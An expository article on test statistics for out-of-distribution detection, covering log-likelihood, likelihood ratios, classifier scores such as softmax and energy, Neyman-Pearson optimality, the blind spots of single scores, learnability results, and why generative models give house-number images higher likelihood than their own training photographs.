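# Test Statistics for Out-of-Distribution Detection: Likelihood, Likelihood Ratios and Classifier Scores

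## Deciding from a single score whether an input is out of distribution

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input to a machine-learning model did not come from the distribution that produced the model's training data. Inputs that did come from it are in-distribution (ID). The task matters because a neural network returns an output for every input, and its output for an unfamiliar input can be as confident as any other. Most detectors compute a single number from the input, which statisticians call a test statistic and machine-learning researchers usually call a score, and flag the input when that number crosses a threshold. Detectors differ mainly in which number they compute.

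Suppose a classifier sorts small photographs into ten classes of animals and vehicles, and a camera sends it a picture of a house number, a white 3 on a brick wall. None of the ten labels is correct, but the network still produces a raw score for each class, say 4 for truck, 3 for ship and 0 for each of the other eight. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by their sum, which gives truck a probability of 0.66. A simple detector uses this largest probability as its statistic, on the expectation that unfamiliar images spread the probability over more classes. Whether 0.66 is suspiciously low depends on how familiar images score, so the engineer runs the classifier on animal and vehicle photographs that were not used in training. If 5% of them score below 0.58 and the engineer sets the threshold there, the house number passes and the system reports a truck.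 An engineer willing to flag 15% of ordinary photographs might set the threshold at 0.70, which would also flag the house number.

### The test behind the threshold

In statistical terms the detector runs a hypothesis test on a sample of one. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, write the null hypothesis H₀ and the alternative Hₐ as

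H₀: x ~ P

Hₐ: x ~ Q, for some Q in a family 𝒬 that does not contain P

Here x is the input, P is the training distribution, and 𝒬 is the set of alternative distributions that OOD inputs might come from. The statistic φ can be any function that turns x into one number. A typical rule rejects H₀ and flags the input as OOD when φ(x) < k.

Out-of-distribution detection is harder than the goodness-of-fit testing taught in a statistics course. Those tests usually assess a whole batch of observations, whereas a detector must assess each input before anyone acts on the classifier's output. We also rarely know which alternatives belong in 𝒬. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that if 𝒬 contains every distribution except P, then every statistic does no better than guessing against some of them.

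Setting the threshold requires no knowledge of 𝒬. The false alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to choose a false alarm rate α that is tolerable for the application and then set the threshold from the scores of ID inputs. Power, the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags, is defined only for a specific Q. At the same threshold, a detector can have high power against television static and almost none against photographs of an animal that resembles a deer.

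An equivalent procedure converts the score into a p-value, the probability that an ID input scores as low as this one or lower, and flags the input when the p-value is at most α. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, compute it from n held-out ID scores as

u = (1 + number of held-out scores at or below the new one) / (n + 1)

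If 120 of 999 held-out photographs score 0.66 or lower, the house number gets u = 121/1000 = 0.121, which is too high to flag at α = 0.05. If a new ID input is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that all orderings of the n + 1 scores are equally likely, the chance that its u is α or less is at most α, whatever the distribution of the scores. Training images make poor references because a network usually fits them more closely than it fits new images. They therefore tend to score as more familiar, and a threshold that flags 5% of them will flag more than 5% of new ID inputs.

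The guarantee holds on average over the held-out sets the engineer might have collected, so with any one set the actual rate will differ slightly from the target. For a test that combines several statistics, *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) bounds this error and shows that the bound tightens as the calibration set grows.

It also averages over all ID inputs, which can hide differences between groups of them. Lee and colleagues study object detectors, networks that draw a box around each object they find, and give a toy example in which the statistic is a distance. ID objects have a mean distance of 10 in small boxes and 0 in large ones. The mean is 2 units higher for OOD objects in boxes of either size, and all the distances have unit variance. A single threshold for all boxes produces nearly all its false alarms on small boxes and catches no OOD object in a large one. Ranking each box only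 against ID boxes of its own size evens out the false alarms. It also raises the AUROC, a measure of how well the scores separate OOD from ID inputs, from 71% to 92% without changing the distances. A statistic's performance therefore depends partly on the ID inputs used as its reference.

### Power, AUROC and two meanings of "false positive"

Moving the threshold so that a detector flags more inputs raises both its power and its false alarm rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots power against the false alarm rate over all thresholds. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a score more indicative of OOD than a random ID input does. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means chance, and a value below 0.5 means the ranking tends to be reversed. This reversal can occur when low likelihood is used to flag OOD inputs, because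 a generative model trained on images of animals and vehicles tends to assign higher likelihood to images of house numbers.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted at a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of ID inputs. It equals one minus the test's power at a false alarm rate of 5%, so lower values are better.

The name "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" can be confusing because papers disagree about which inputs are the positives. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treat ID images as positive, so a false positive is an OOD image that the detector accepts. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. But Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for image classifiers, treat OOD images as positive.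 The metric is then the share of ID inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, explicitly defines its metric this way.

The two quantities can differ widely. Suppose suspicion scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on ID inputs, and one with mean 3 and standard deviation 2 on OOD inputs. The threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs also accepts 25% of OOD inputs. The threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs also flags 61% of ID inputs. A table could therefore correctly report either 25 or 61 for this detector under the same column heading. Its AUROC is 0.91 under either convention, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still accept a quarter of OOD inputs at the first threshold.

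None of these measures depends on how common OOD inputs are, but their frequency matters a great deal in deployment. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a detector with 75% power and a 5% false alarm rate raises about 67 false alarms for every correct one.

### What the two kinds of model supply

A generative model learns to imitate P, and the kinds that serve in OOD detection also assign a probability or density, or an approximation to one, to any given input. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, single out two kinds that do this explicitly:

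- An autoregressive model predicts each pixel value from the values before it. The product of the probabilities it gave to the actual values is the probability of the image.
- A normalizing flow is an invertible network that maps images to a simple distribution such as a Gaussian. The density of an image is the Gaussian density at the mapped point, times the factor by which the map stretches volume there.

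A variational autoencoder encodes an image as a short latent code and decodes the code back into an image. Adding up every possible code's contribution to the image's likelihood is infeasible, so the model gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood instead. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images in many small steps. Its training loss is closely related to a similar bound, and some detectors use this loss as the score. Li and colleagues do this with the Diffusion Transformer.

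Image log-likelihoods have magnitudes in the thousands, so researchers often convert them to bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x) / D, where D is the number of pixel values. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has D = 3,072. A model that assigned equal probability to all 256 brightness levels for every pixel value would score 8 bits per dimension. A good model scores much lower, because fewer bits mean higher likelihood. Even a difference of 0.1 bits per dimension changes the likelihood of such an image by a factor of about 2³⁰⁷. Raw values from flows and the usual autoregressive models are not directly comparable, because flows give densities, which can exceed 1, and autoregressive models give probabilities.

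A classifier instead estimates the probability of each label given the input. Its earlier layers turn the image into a vector of features, and the last layer turns the features into one logit per class (the raw scores 4, 3 and 0 in the house-number example). Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. A detector can compute its statistic from the features, the logits or the probabilities. Each stage keeps less information than the one before. For instance, adding 5 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. None of the stages estimates how common such an image is under P, because the network is trained only to tell the known classes apart.

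### Kinds of unfamiliar input

Li and colleagues distinguish two types of shift. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class absent from training, so none of the available labels is right, as with the house number. In a covariate shift, the input looks different but its label is still valid, as when a photograph is noisy or is replaced by a cartoon of the same kind of object.

Taken literally, H₀ is false for a blurred photograph of a dog, since blurred photographs come from a different distribution than sharp ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* counts such images as ID in what it calls full-spectrum detection, because a classifier should recognise the dog anyway, so flagging the image is a false alarm. A hospital that wants to know when images start arriving from a new scanner would count the same kind of flag as a success. Whether the flag is correct depends on what the user wants to know, so the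 statistic alone cannot determine it.

Semantic shifts also vary in their distance from the training data. Near-OOD inputs resemble it in some respect, and far-OOD inputs differ more plainly. For a classifier of animals and vehicles, *OpenOOD v1.5* groups inputs by content, with photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, in the near group and digits, textures and scenery in the far group. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for content to separate near from far clearly, so the benchmark groups the OOD sets for ImageNet by how well existing detectors do on them. The finding that far-OOD inputs are easier to detect on ImageNet therefore largely follows from how the groups were defined.

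An outlier, by contrast, is a rare input from P itself. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, illustrate the difference with a one-dimensional example. The training distribution is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD inputs come from a much narrower normal distribution around 0. A draw of 3.2 from the training distribution is an outlier, since only about one draw in 700 lands that far from the mean, but it is still ID. A draw of 0.05 from the narrower distribution is OOD, even though it looks ordinary. Whether an input is OOD depends on which distribution it came from, and the value 0.05 alone is not enough to determine that.

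The formal definition in *OpenOOD v1.5* excludes this case because it requires an OOD distribution to put its mass where P has practically none. That is reasonable for images of house numbers compared with images of animals and vehicles, but it is an extra assumption that Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath do not include in their statement of the hypothesis test.

A few image sets recur throughout the experimental literature, each serving as ID data in some experiments and many as OOD data in others:

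- **CIFAR-10**: colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- **SVHN**: small colour crops of house numbers from street-level photographs.
- **MNIST**: handwritten digits in greyscale, 28 by 28 pixels.
- **FashionMNIST**: items of clothing in the same greyscale format as MNIST.
- **CelebA**: photographs of celebrities' faces.
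- **ImageNet**: about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, at much higher resolution than CIFAR-10.

### The main statistics

In the formulas, p(x) is the probability or density of x under a generative model of the ID data, and p₀(x) is its probability or density under a background model, a second generative model that captures only general properties of images. H is the average of −log p over ID inputs, and L(x) is the length of the image in bits after lossless compression. For a classifier, fₖ(x) is the logit of class k, pₖ(x) is its softmax probability, and h(x) is the feature vector. The mean feature vector of class k is μₖ, and C is the covariance matrix of the features around their class means.

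| Model | Statistic | Formula | Suspicious when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative | Log-likelihood | log p(x) | low |
| Generative | Typicality | distance between −log p(x) and H | high |
| Generative | Likelihood ratio | log p(x) − log p₀(x) | low |
| Generative | Complexity-corrected likelihood | −log₂ p(x) − L(x) | high |
| Classifier | Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | maxₖ pₖ(x) | low |
| Classifier | Energy score | log Σₖ exp fₖ(x) | low |
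| Classifier | Mahalanobis distance | minₖ (h(x) − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h(x) − μₖ) | high |

Sign conventions vary between papers. Zhang and Wischik, for example, write the complexity-corrected score as log₂ p(x) + L(x), so low values suggest that an input is out of distribution.

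## Why no statistic is best against every alternative

When we know the distribution Q that unfamiliar inputs come from, the best statistic is the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x), where q and p are the densities of Q and of the training distribution P, or their probabilities if inputs are discrete. The detector flags x when the ratio exceeds a threshold t. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no test with the same or a lower false alarm rate has more power against Q, a result now called the Neyman-Pearson lemma.

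When false alarms are limited, a test should first flag the types of input that give the most detections per false alarm. Suppose striped images make up 5% of ID inputs and 40% of OOD inputs, while blurred images make up 5% of ID inputs and 10% of OOD inputs. Flagging either type adds five percentage points to the false-alarm rate, but flagging striped images catches four times as many OOD inputs. The ratio of OOD frequency to ID frequency is 8 for striped images and 2 for blurred ones, so the ratio test flags striped images first. A statistic that depended only on how common each type is among ID inputs would give both types the same score.

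The proof applies the same accounting to every input. Let A be the set of inputs that the ratio test flags, and B the set that a rival test flags, with P(B) ≤ P(A). Every input in A but not in B has q > tp, and every input in B but not in A has q ≤ tp. The inputs in both sets cancel, which leaves

Q(A) − Q(B) = Q(A∖B) − Q(B∖A) ≥ t [P(A∖B) − P(B∖A)] = t [P(A) − P(B)] ≥ 0

Q(A) is the power of the ratio test and Q(B) the power of its rival, so the rival cannot have higher power. This holds at every false alarm rate, so the ratio also has the highest possible AUROC for that P and Q. Any increasing function of the ratio, such as log q(x) − log p(x), ranks inputs in the same order and is equally good.

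### What the density of the training data leaves out

Bayes' rule leads to the same ratio. If π is the share of OOD inputs in deployment, the odds that a given input x is OOD are

Pr(OOD | x) / Pr(ID | x) = π/(1 − π) × q(x)/p(x)

The factor π/(1 − π) is the same for every input, so only q(x)/p(x) affects the ranking. If one input in a thousand is OOD, q(x)/p(x) must reach 999 before x is as likely to be OOD as ID.

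Li and colleagues make this argument against using generative models as detectors. A model of the ID data gives p(x), but two inputs with the same p(x) can have very different values of q(x). Their example is a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common and the model learns how frequent each breed is, it gives a typical dog about a hundredth of the probability of a typical cat. A likelihood test would then rate dogs as far more anomalous than cats. But if the user wants to detect other animals, q is close to zero for both dogs and cats, so the test should flag neither.

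Flagging the inputs with the lowest density p(x) is optimal for some choices of Q. If Q is uniform over all possible images, q is constant and the ratio q/p is proportional to 1/p(x), so low density is the best criterion. Samples from this Q look like television static. Low density is also the best criterion when P is a normal distribution and Q is a wider one with the same centre, because q/p then rises as p falls. In general, a statistic that is low for suspicious inputs is optimal against exactly those alternatives for which q/p falls as the statistic rises. Anyone who thresholds the likelihood is therefore implicitly assuming an alternative for which q/p falls as p rises.

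### Two normal distributions

Li and colleagues illustrate the gap between density and ratio with P = N(0,1) and Q = N(2,1), normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and 2. The log-likelihood ratio is

log q(x) − log p(x) = x²/2 − (x − 2)²/2 = 2x − 2

The ratio of the OOD density to the ID density p(x) increases with x, so the best test flags large values of x. A likelihood test instead flags large values of |x|, because p(x) depends only on the distance from zero. The inputs 2 and −2 have the same density under P, but the ratio is about 7.4 at 2 and 0.0025 at −2. If half of all inputs were OOD, an input of 2 would be about seven times as likely to be OOD as ID, while an input of −2 would be about 400 times as likely to be ID as OOD.

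Both AUROCs have exact formulas. Let X be a draw from P and Y an independent draw from Q. The ratio ranks the pair correctly when Y > X. Since Y − X is normal with mean 2 and variance 2,

Pr(Y > X) = Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.921

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The density ranks the pair correctly when |Y| > |X|, which is the same as (Y − X)(Y + X) > 0. Both factors are normal with mean 2 and variance 2, and they are independent because X and Y have equal variances. Their product is positive when both are positive or both are negative, so

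Pr(|Y| > |X|) = 0.9214² + 0.0786² ≈ 0.855

At a false alarm rate of 5%, the likelihood test flags |x| > 1.96 and catches 52% of OOD inputs, while the ratio test flags x > 1.645 and catches 64%. Half of the likelihood test's false alarms are inputs below −1.96, where only about 4 in 100,000 draws from Q fall.

The advantage of the ratio disappears if we are wrong about Q. If the OOD inputs come from N(−2,1) instead, flagging large x gives an AUROC of 0.079, far worse than guessing, while the density still gives 0.855. Against an even mixture of N(2,1) and N(−2,1), the density is the best statistic, because the ratio for the mixture is proportional to e²ˣ + e⁻²ˣ, which grows with |x|. The density is therefore the better choice for someone who expects a shift of this size but does not know its direction.

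### A worse model can be a better detector

Li and colleagues then replace the true density with that of a model N(μ,1) and ask which μ gives the best detection of N(2,1). The calculation above carries over with X − μ and Y − μ in place of X and Y, and gives

AUROC(μ) = 0.079 + 0.843 Φ(√2 (1 − μ))

On ID data, the model's average log-likelihood is μ²/2 below that of the true distribution.

| μ | Average log-likelihood lost on ID data | AUROC against N(2,1) |
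|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 |
| −2 | 2 | 0.921 |
| towards −∞ | grows without limit | approaches 0.921 |

The AUROC keeps rising as μ goes to minus infinity, although the fit to the ID data becomes arbitrarily bad. The model's density ranks inputs by their distance from μ. When μ lies far to the left of all the data, the most distant inputs are the largest ones, so the density ranks inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio. The models with μ = 1 and μ = −1 fit the ID data equally badly, but the model with μ = 1 detects Q no better than chance, while the model with μ = −1 comes very close to the optimum. How well a model fits P therefore does not determine how well its likelihood detects a particular Q.

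Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath give a general version of this argument. For any Q that overlaps with P, they construct a wrong model with density proportional to p(x)/q(x). Its likelihood ranks inputs exactly as the likelihood ratio does, so by the Neyman-Pearson lemma it detects Q at least as well as the true density, and usually better. The construction requires p/q to have a finite integral. In the example with two normal distributions, p/q is proportional to e⁻²ˣ, which grows without limit as x decreases, so no finite μ reaches the optimum.

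They also produced the effect with a neural network. They treated a pretrained Glow, a kind of normalizing flow, as the true distribution P, so they knew its density exactly. They then trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 samples from P, stopping after 50 epochs. The small model fit new samples from P less well than the true density did, averaging 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but it separated them from CelebA faces slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96. This is evidence that a worse model can be a better detector, but the gain is small and concerns a single OOD set, so it doesn't justify training models badly on purpose.

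Li and colleagues found a similar conflict in the features of a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on ImageNet. They modelled the features as a mixture of normal distributions and gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix. As they did so, the fit to ImageNet worsened, but the AUROC for detecting photographs of classes outside ImageNet's thousand rose throughout.

### Alternatives that leave the score unchanged

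We have to choose a statistic φ before the OOD inputs arrive, without knowing Q. Proposition 1 of Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath shows that, if the score φ(x) does not always determine x, there are distributions Q, different from P, against which the test's power equals its false alarm rate at every threshold, so its AUROC is 0.5. This holds even when φ uses perfect knowledge of P, so the failure is not due to poor modelling.

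The proof constructs such a Q by moving probability between inputs that have the same score:

1. Take a range of score values that occurs with positive probability and in which different inputs share a score.
2. At each of these values, choose a group of inputs that holds some, but not all, of the probability at that score.
3. Multiply the probability of the group by a factor between 0 and 1, then scale up all the inputs at that score until their total is what it was before.

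Suppose some outcomes with the same score hold half of the probability that P assigns to that score. If Q multiplies their probabilities by 0.5, then rescales all outcomes with that score to keep their total probability unchanged, their share falls to a third. Q therefore differs from P, but the score has the same distribution under both, so any rule based only on the score flags the same fraction of samples from each. For example, every face of a fair die has probability 1/6, so log p is the same for every throw, and no threshold on log p can detect a die that always lands on six.

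The condition is easy to meet, since even a small image has thousands of pixel values and the score is a single number. In theory, a statistic could avoid it by giving every possible image a different score, but any such statistic would still do worse than guessing against some alternative. For example, let Q be the half of P that the statistic rates as most familiar. At any false alarm rate below 50%, the detector catches nothing from Q, and its AUROC is about 0.25, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

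These alternatives are artificial, since nobody would build a detector to catch the more familiar half of the training distribution. The proposition rules out a statistic that works against every alternative, but it does not show whether a particular statistic fails on house numbers or on medical scans from a new machine. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath conclude that comparing two statistics is useful only once researchers have specified the alternatives that matter.

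### Moving probability around a circle

In their two-dimensional example of the construction, P is the standard normal distribution with independent coordinates x₁ and x₂. Its density depends only on the distance from the origin, so each level set, meaning a set of points with equal density, is a circle around the origin.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath build two alternatives, Q and R, by drawing points from P and moving them along these circles. For Q, they reverse the sign of x₂ whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs. For R, they move each point to the line x₁ = x₂.

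| Point drawn from P | Position under Q | Position under R | Distance from origin | log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | −2.34 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.6, −0.8) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | −2.34 |
| (1.2, −1.6) | (1.2, 1.6) | (1.41, 1.41) | 2 | −3.84 |

On a scatter plot, samples from P form a round cloud. Samples from Q fill only the upper right and lower left quarters of that cloud, and samples from R lie on a line. The three plots are easy to tell apart by eye, but their histograms of log p are identical. Typicality, the distance between −log p(x) and its average, cannot separate them either, because it is computed from log p.

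Other statistics detect these alternatives. Flagging points whose coordinates have the same sign gives an AUROC of 0.75 against Q, the highest any statistic can achieve, and checking whether x₁ = x₂ detects R without error. But the sign rule fails when the OOD inputs come from a normal distribution ten times as wide as P in every direction. The signs of the coordinates then agree as often as they do under P, so the rule's AUROC falls to 0.5, while log p reaches 0.99.

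The example suggests that we can examine any statistic by finding the changes to an input that leave its score the same, and then asking which real alternatives consist of such changes. These alternatives form the statistic's blind spot, along with those that barely alter the distribution of the score. In principle, this search can find every alternative that leaves the distribution of the score exactly the same, because if φ has the same distribution under P and Q, replacing a draw from P with a random Q input that has the same score gives a draw from Q.

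In the two-dimensional example, movements along a circle leave log p unchanged. A real alternative of this kind would be a fault that makes the normally independent errors of two gauges always share a sign. The maximum softmax probability is unchanged by any redistribution of probability among the less likely classes. The house number that received 0.66 for truck would keep that score whether the remaining 0.34 all went to ship or was spread over nine classes. Whether such changes occur in practice depends on the application and can't be determined from the statistic's formula.

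### When the distributions overlap

Even the best statistic reaches only 0.75 against Q in the example above, because half of the samples from P fall in the region that Q occupies. Proposition 2 of Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath states more generally that every test makes errors if Q puts some of its mass inside the support of P, the region over which P spreads its mass. As worded, the proposition is slightly too strong, and their own distribution R is a counterexample. R lies entirely on the diagonal line, which is inside the support of P but has zero probability under P, so a test can separate the two without error. The proposition does hold when both distributions have densities.

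The unavoidable error is the lowest possible sum of the false alarm rate and the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses. It equals the integral of the smaller of p(x) and q(x). For N(0,1) and N(2,1) it is 0.32, which a threshold at x = 1 achieves with a false alarm rate and a miss rate of 16% each.

If the ID and OOD supports do not overlap, the true density is a perfect statistic, since it is positive on ID inputs and zero on OOD inputs. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath think this is true of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, because nobody would expect to find a house number among photographs of animals and vehicles, however many they collected. They acknowledge that no experiment can test this assumption. If it is right, the high likelihoods that models assign to house numbers are estimation errors.

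The density's AUROC also depends on the choice of coordinates. In the one-dimensional example, we could describe each input by the share of the standard normal distribution that lies below it. Under P this share is uniform between 0 and 1, so all inputs have the same density and the AUROC of the density falls from 0.855 to 0.5. The ratio keeps its AUROC of 0.921, because the change multiplies p and q by the same factor at each input, and that factor cancels. As Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath point out, an input outside the support of P stays outside it in any coordinates, so the density has this weakness only where the supports overlap.

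### What can be learned from ID data alone

A real detector has only a finite sample from P, not P's true density. Learning theorists therefore ask which restrictions on the alternatives would let an algorithm learn detection from ID data alone.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study algorithms that receive n labelled ID inputs and no OOD inputs, and must return a classifier that labels ID inputs correctly and flags OOD inputs. They call detection learnable over a family of pairs of ID and OOD distributions if a single algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error achievable within its class of classifiers as n grows, at a rate that holds for every pair in the family. They define learnability for AUROC similarly.

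Detection is not learnable in this sense over the family of all pairs, and restricting the family to pairs with disjoint supports does not always make it learnable. For detectors built from fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable under this restriction if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. The set of 32 by 32 pixel colour digital images is finite but has 256³⁰⁷² members. We can therefore infer little about a detector trained on 50,000 of them from a guarantee about unlimited training data.

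Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, obtain more positive results by relaxing uniform learnability, which requires one sample size to suffice for every pair in the family. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm must still reach any desired accuracy, but the number of samples it needs may depend on the distribution. They also ignore the class labels and study only the decision between ID and OOD.

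| Assumption about the ID and OOD distributions | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | If the ID support has a known maximum diameter |
| Disjoint supports, and a smooth density for ID or OOD inputs | Yes | If the ID support has a known maximum diameter |
| Disjoint supports, and a convex ID support in two or more dimensions | No | No |
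| The same, and the ID distribution has a density | Yes | No |

If a share α of inputs is OOD, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for every pair of ID and OOD distributions with disjoint supports. With α = 0.1 the limit is 9%, only one percentage point below the error of a detector that accepts everything. This is because any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many such pairs, and an algorithm that guards against all of them has to flag too many ID inputs.

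This result also refutes a conjecture from the 2022 conference paper that Fang and colleagues later extended. The conjecture was that detection is learnable whenever some rule in the class is perfect and the class has a finite VC dimension, the largest number of points that its rules can split in every possible way. Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample is a class with a VC dimension of 1, in which each rule accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one.

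The positive results are more useful for choosing a statistic, because each assumption leads to a different one. Garov and Chaudhuri accept an input only if no pair of ID and OOD distributions in the family could have produced both the training sample and that input as OOD. If the ID and OOD supports are more than τ apart, every point within τ of a training example is safe to accept, so the statistic is the distance to the nearest training example and the threshold is τ. This detector never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training sample covers more of the ID support.

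Hölder continuity, a smoothness condition, limits how fast a density can change between nearby points. If the OOD density is smooth and zero on the ID support, it must also be small just outside that support. Accepting only inputs within a small distance of a training example therefore accepts few OOD inputs, and the statistic is again distance. If the ID density is smooth instead, regions where it is high must lie away from the OOD support. The algorithm then estimates the ID density and accepts inputs where the estimate is above a threshold, which is a likelihood test.

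A convex support contains the line segment between any two of its points, so the detector can safely accept everything inside the convex hull of the sample, the smallest convex region that contains it. The detector can still perform badly if the ID distribution has no density. Garov and Chaudhuri describe such a distribution, which puts a small share ε of its mass inside a disc and the rest on the edge. The convex hull of any finite sample touches the edge only at the sampled points, so the detector flags at least a share 1 − ε of new ID inputs.

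Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work in practice because real distributions and benchmarks have favourable properties like these. That is plausible, but their results are theoretical and require the engineer to know τ in advance. The number of balls of fixed radius needed to cover a region also grows exponentially with its dimension, so a nearest-example detector on raw pixels could need more photographs than anyone could collect. Measuring distance between a classifier's features reduces the dimension, but works only if those features separate OOD inputs from ID ones.

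## Log-likelihood and the inputs it ranks too high

The simplest way to use a generative model as a detector is to flag the inputs to which it assigns low density. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, proposed this as a check on neural networks in industrial use, where inputs unlike the training data were an important source of errors. Deep generative models later made the same test possible for whole images. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, describe fitting a density model to the training inputs and setting the threshold so that inputs with density above it hold, say, 95% of the probability.

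### How the models compute log p(x)

For an autoregressive model that predicts the pixel values x₁ to x_D in order, the log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave them:

log p(x) = Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

PixelCNN, a convolutional network of this kind, can output a probability for each of the 256 possible brightness levels of the next value. If the three values of a tiny image had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, they would take 1, 2 and 3 bits to encode, an average of 2 bits per dimension. An image of a blank wall takes few bits to encode under such a model, even if the training data contained no walls, because each value is easy to guess from its neighbours.

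A normalizing flow maps the image x to a point z = f(x) with the same number of coordinates, and uses the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

Here p_Z is a simple density, usually a standard normal, and ∂f/∂x is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f scales small volumes around x. For example, in one dimension, f(x) = 2x maps a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 to a standard normal. It maps the input 0.5 to z = 1, where the standard normal density is 0.242. Multiplying this by the scaling factor of 2 gives p(0.5) = 0.484.

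Computing a general determinant for thousands of pixel values would take a lot of computation, so flows such as Glow use layers whose determinants are easy to compute. Each layer splits the values into two halves and copies one half unchanged. Neural networks use the copied half to compute how much to scale and shift each value in the other half. The layer is easy to invert because the scales and shifts can be recomputed from the copied half, and the logarithm of its determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the scale factors.

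### House numbers that outscore the training data

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested the expectation, natural at the time, that a good density model of animals and vehicles would give house numbers a low score. The test involved training Glow on one image set and scoring the test images of another. Lower bits per dimension mean higher likelihood.

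| Glow trained on | Images scored | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, training | 2.902 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST, test | 1.833 |

The log-likelihood of the SVHN house-number images was 1.075 bits per dimension higher than that of the CIFAR-10 test images. Over 3,072 pixel values, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the typical SVHN image had a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of the typical CIFAR-10 image. The whole histogram of SVHN scores was shifted towards higher likelihoods, so the difference was not caused by a few extreme images.

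Glow trained on CelebA faces also gave SVHN a higher likelihood than its own data. When trained on ImageNet, it gave SVHN a much higher likelihood than ImageNet, and CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100 a modestly higher one. But a Glow trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood than SVHN. Images of a single constant colour had the highest likelihood of all, averaging 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model.

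Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. RealNVP, an earlier flow, showed the same behaviour, as did PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder. SVHN scored higher throughout Glow's training, so stopping earlier would not have removed its advantage. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows left the advantage almost unchanged. In the change-of-variables formula, the density at the mapped point was slightly lower for SVHN, but the volume term was much higher and more than made up the difference. The volume term can't be the root cause, however, because SVHN still scored higher when they trained a version of Glow whose layers shift values without scaling them, which makes the volume term the same for every image.

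### "Sits inside of"

They then asked what property of the two image sets could produce this ordering. Suppose P and Q have the same mean x₀, and approximate log p near x₀ by a quadratic function. For a single pixel value, the difference in average log-likelihood is then

E_Q[log p(x)] − E_P[log p(x)] ≈ ½ c (σ_Q² − σ_P²)

where c is the second derivative of log p at x₀, and σ_Q² and σ_P² are the variances of Q and P. At a peak of the density c is negative, so if Q has the smaller variance the product is positive and Q scores higher on average. The version for images replaces c with a matrix of second derivatives and the variances with covariance matrices.

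For the Glow with a constant volume term, the calculation reduces to the variances of the pixel values in each colour channel. Summed over all positions, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, the variances are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10, and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN. All three are smaller for SVHN, so the approximation predicts a higher average likelihood for SVHN at almost any setting of the network's weights. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. Their explanation also predicts that moving pixel values closer to mid-grey would raise an image's likelihood, and it did for both image sets.

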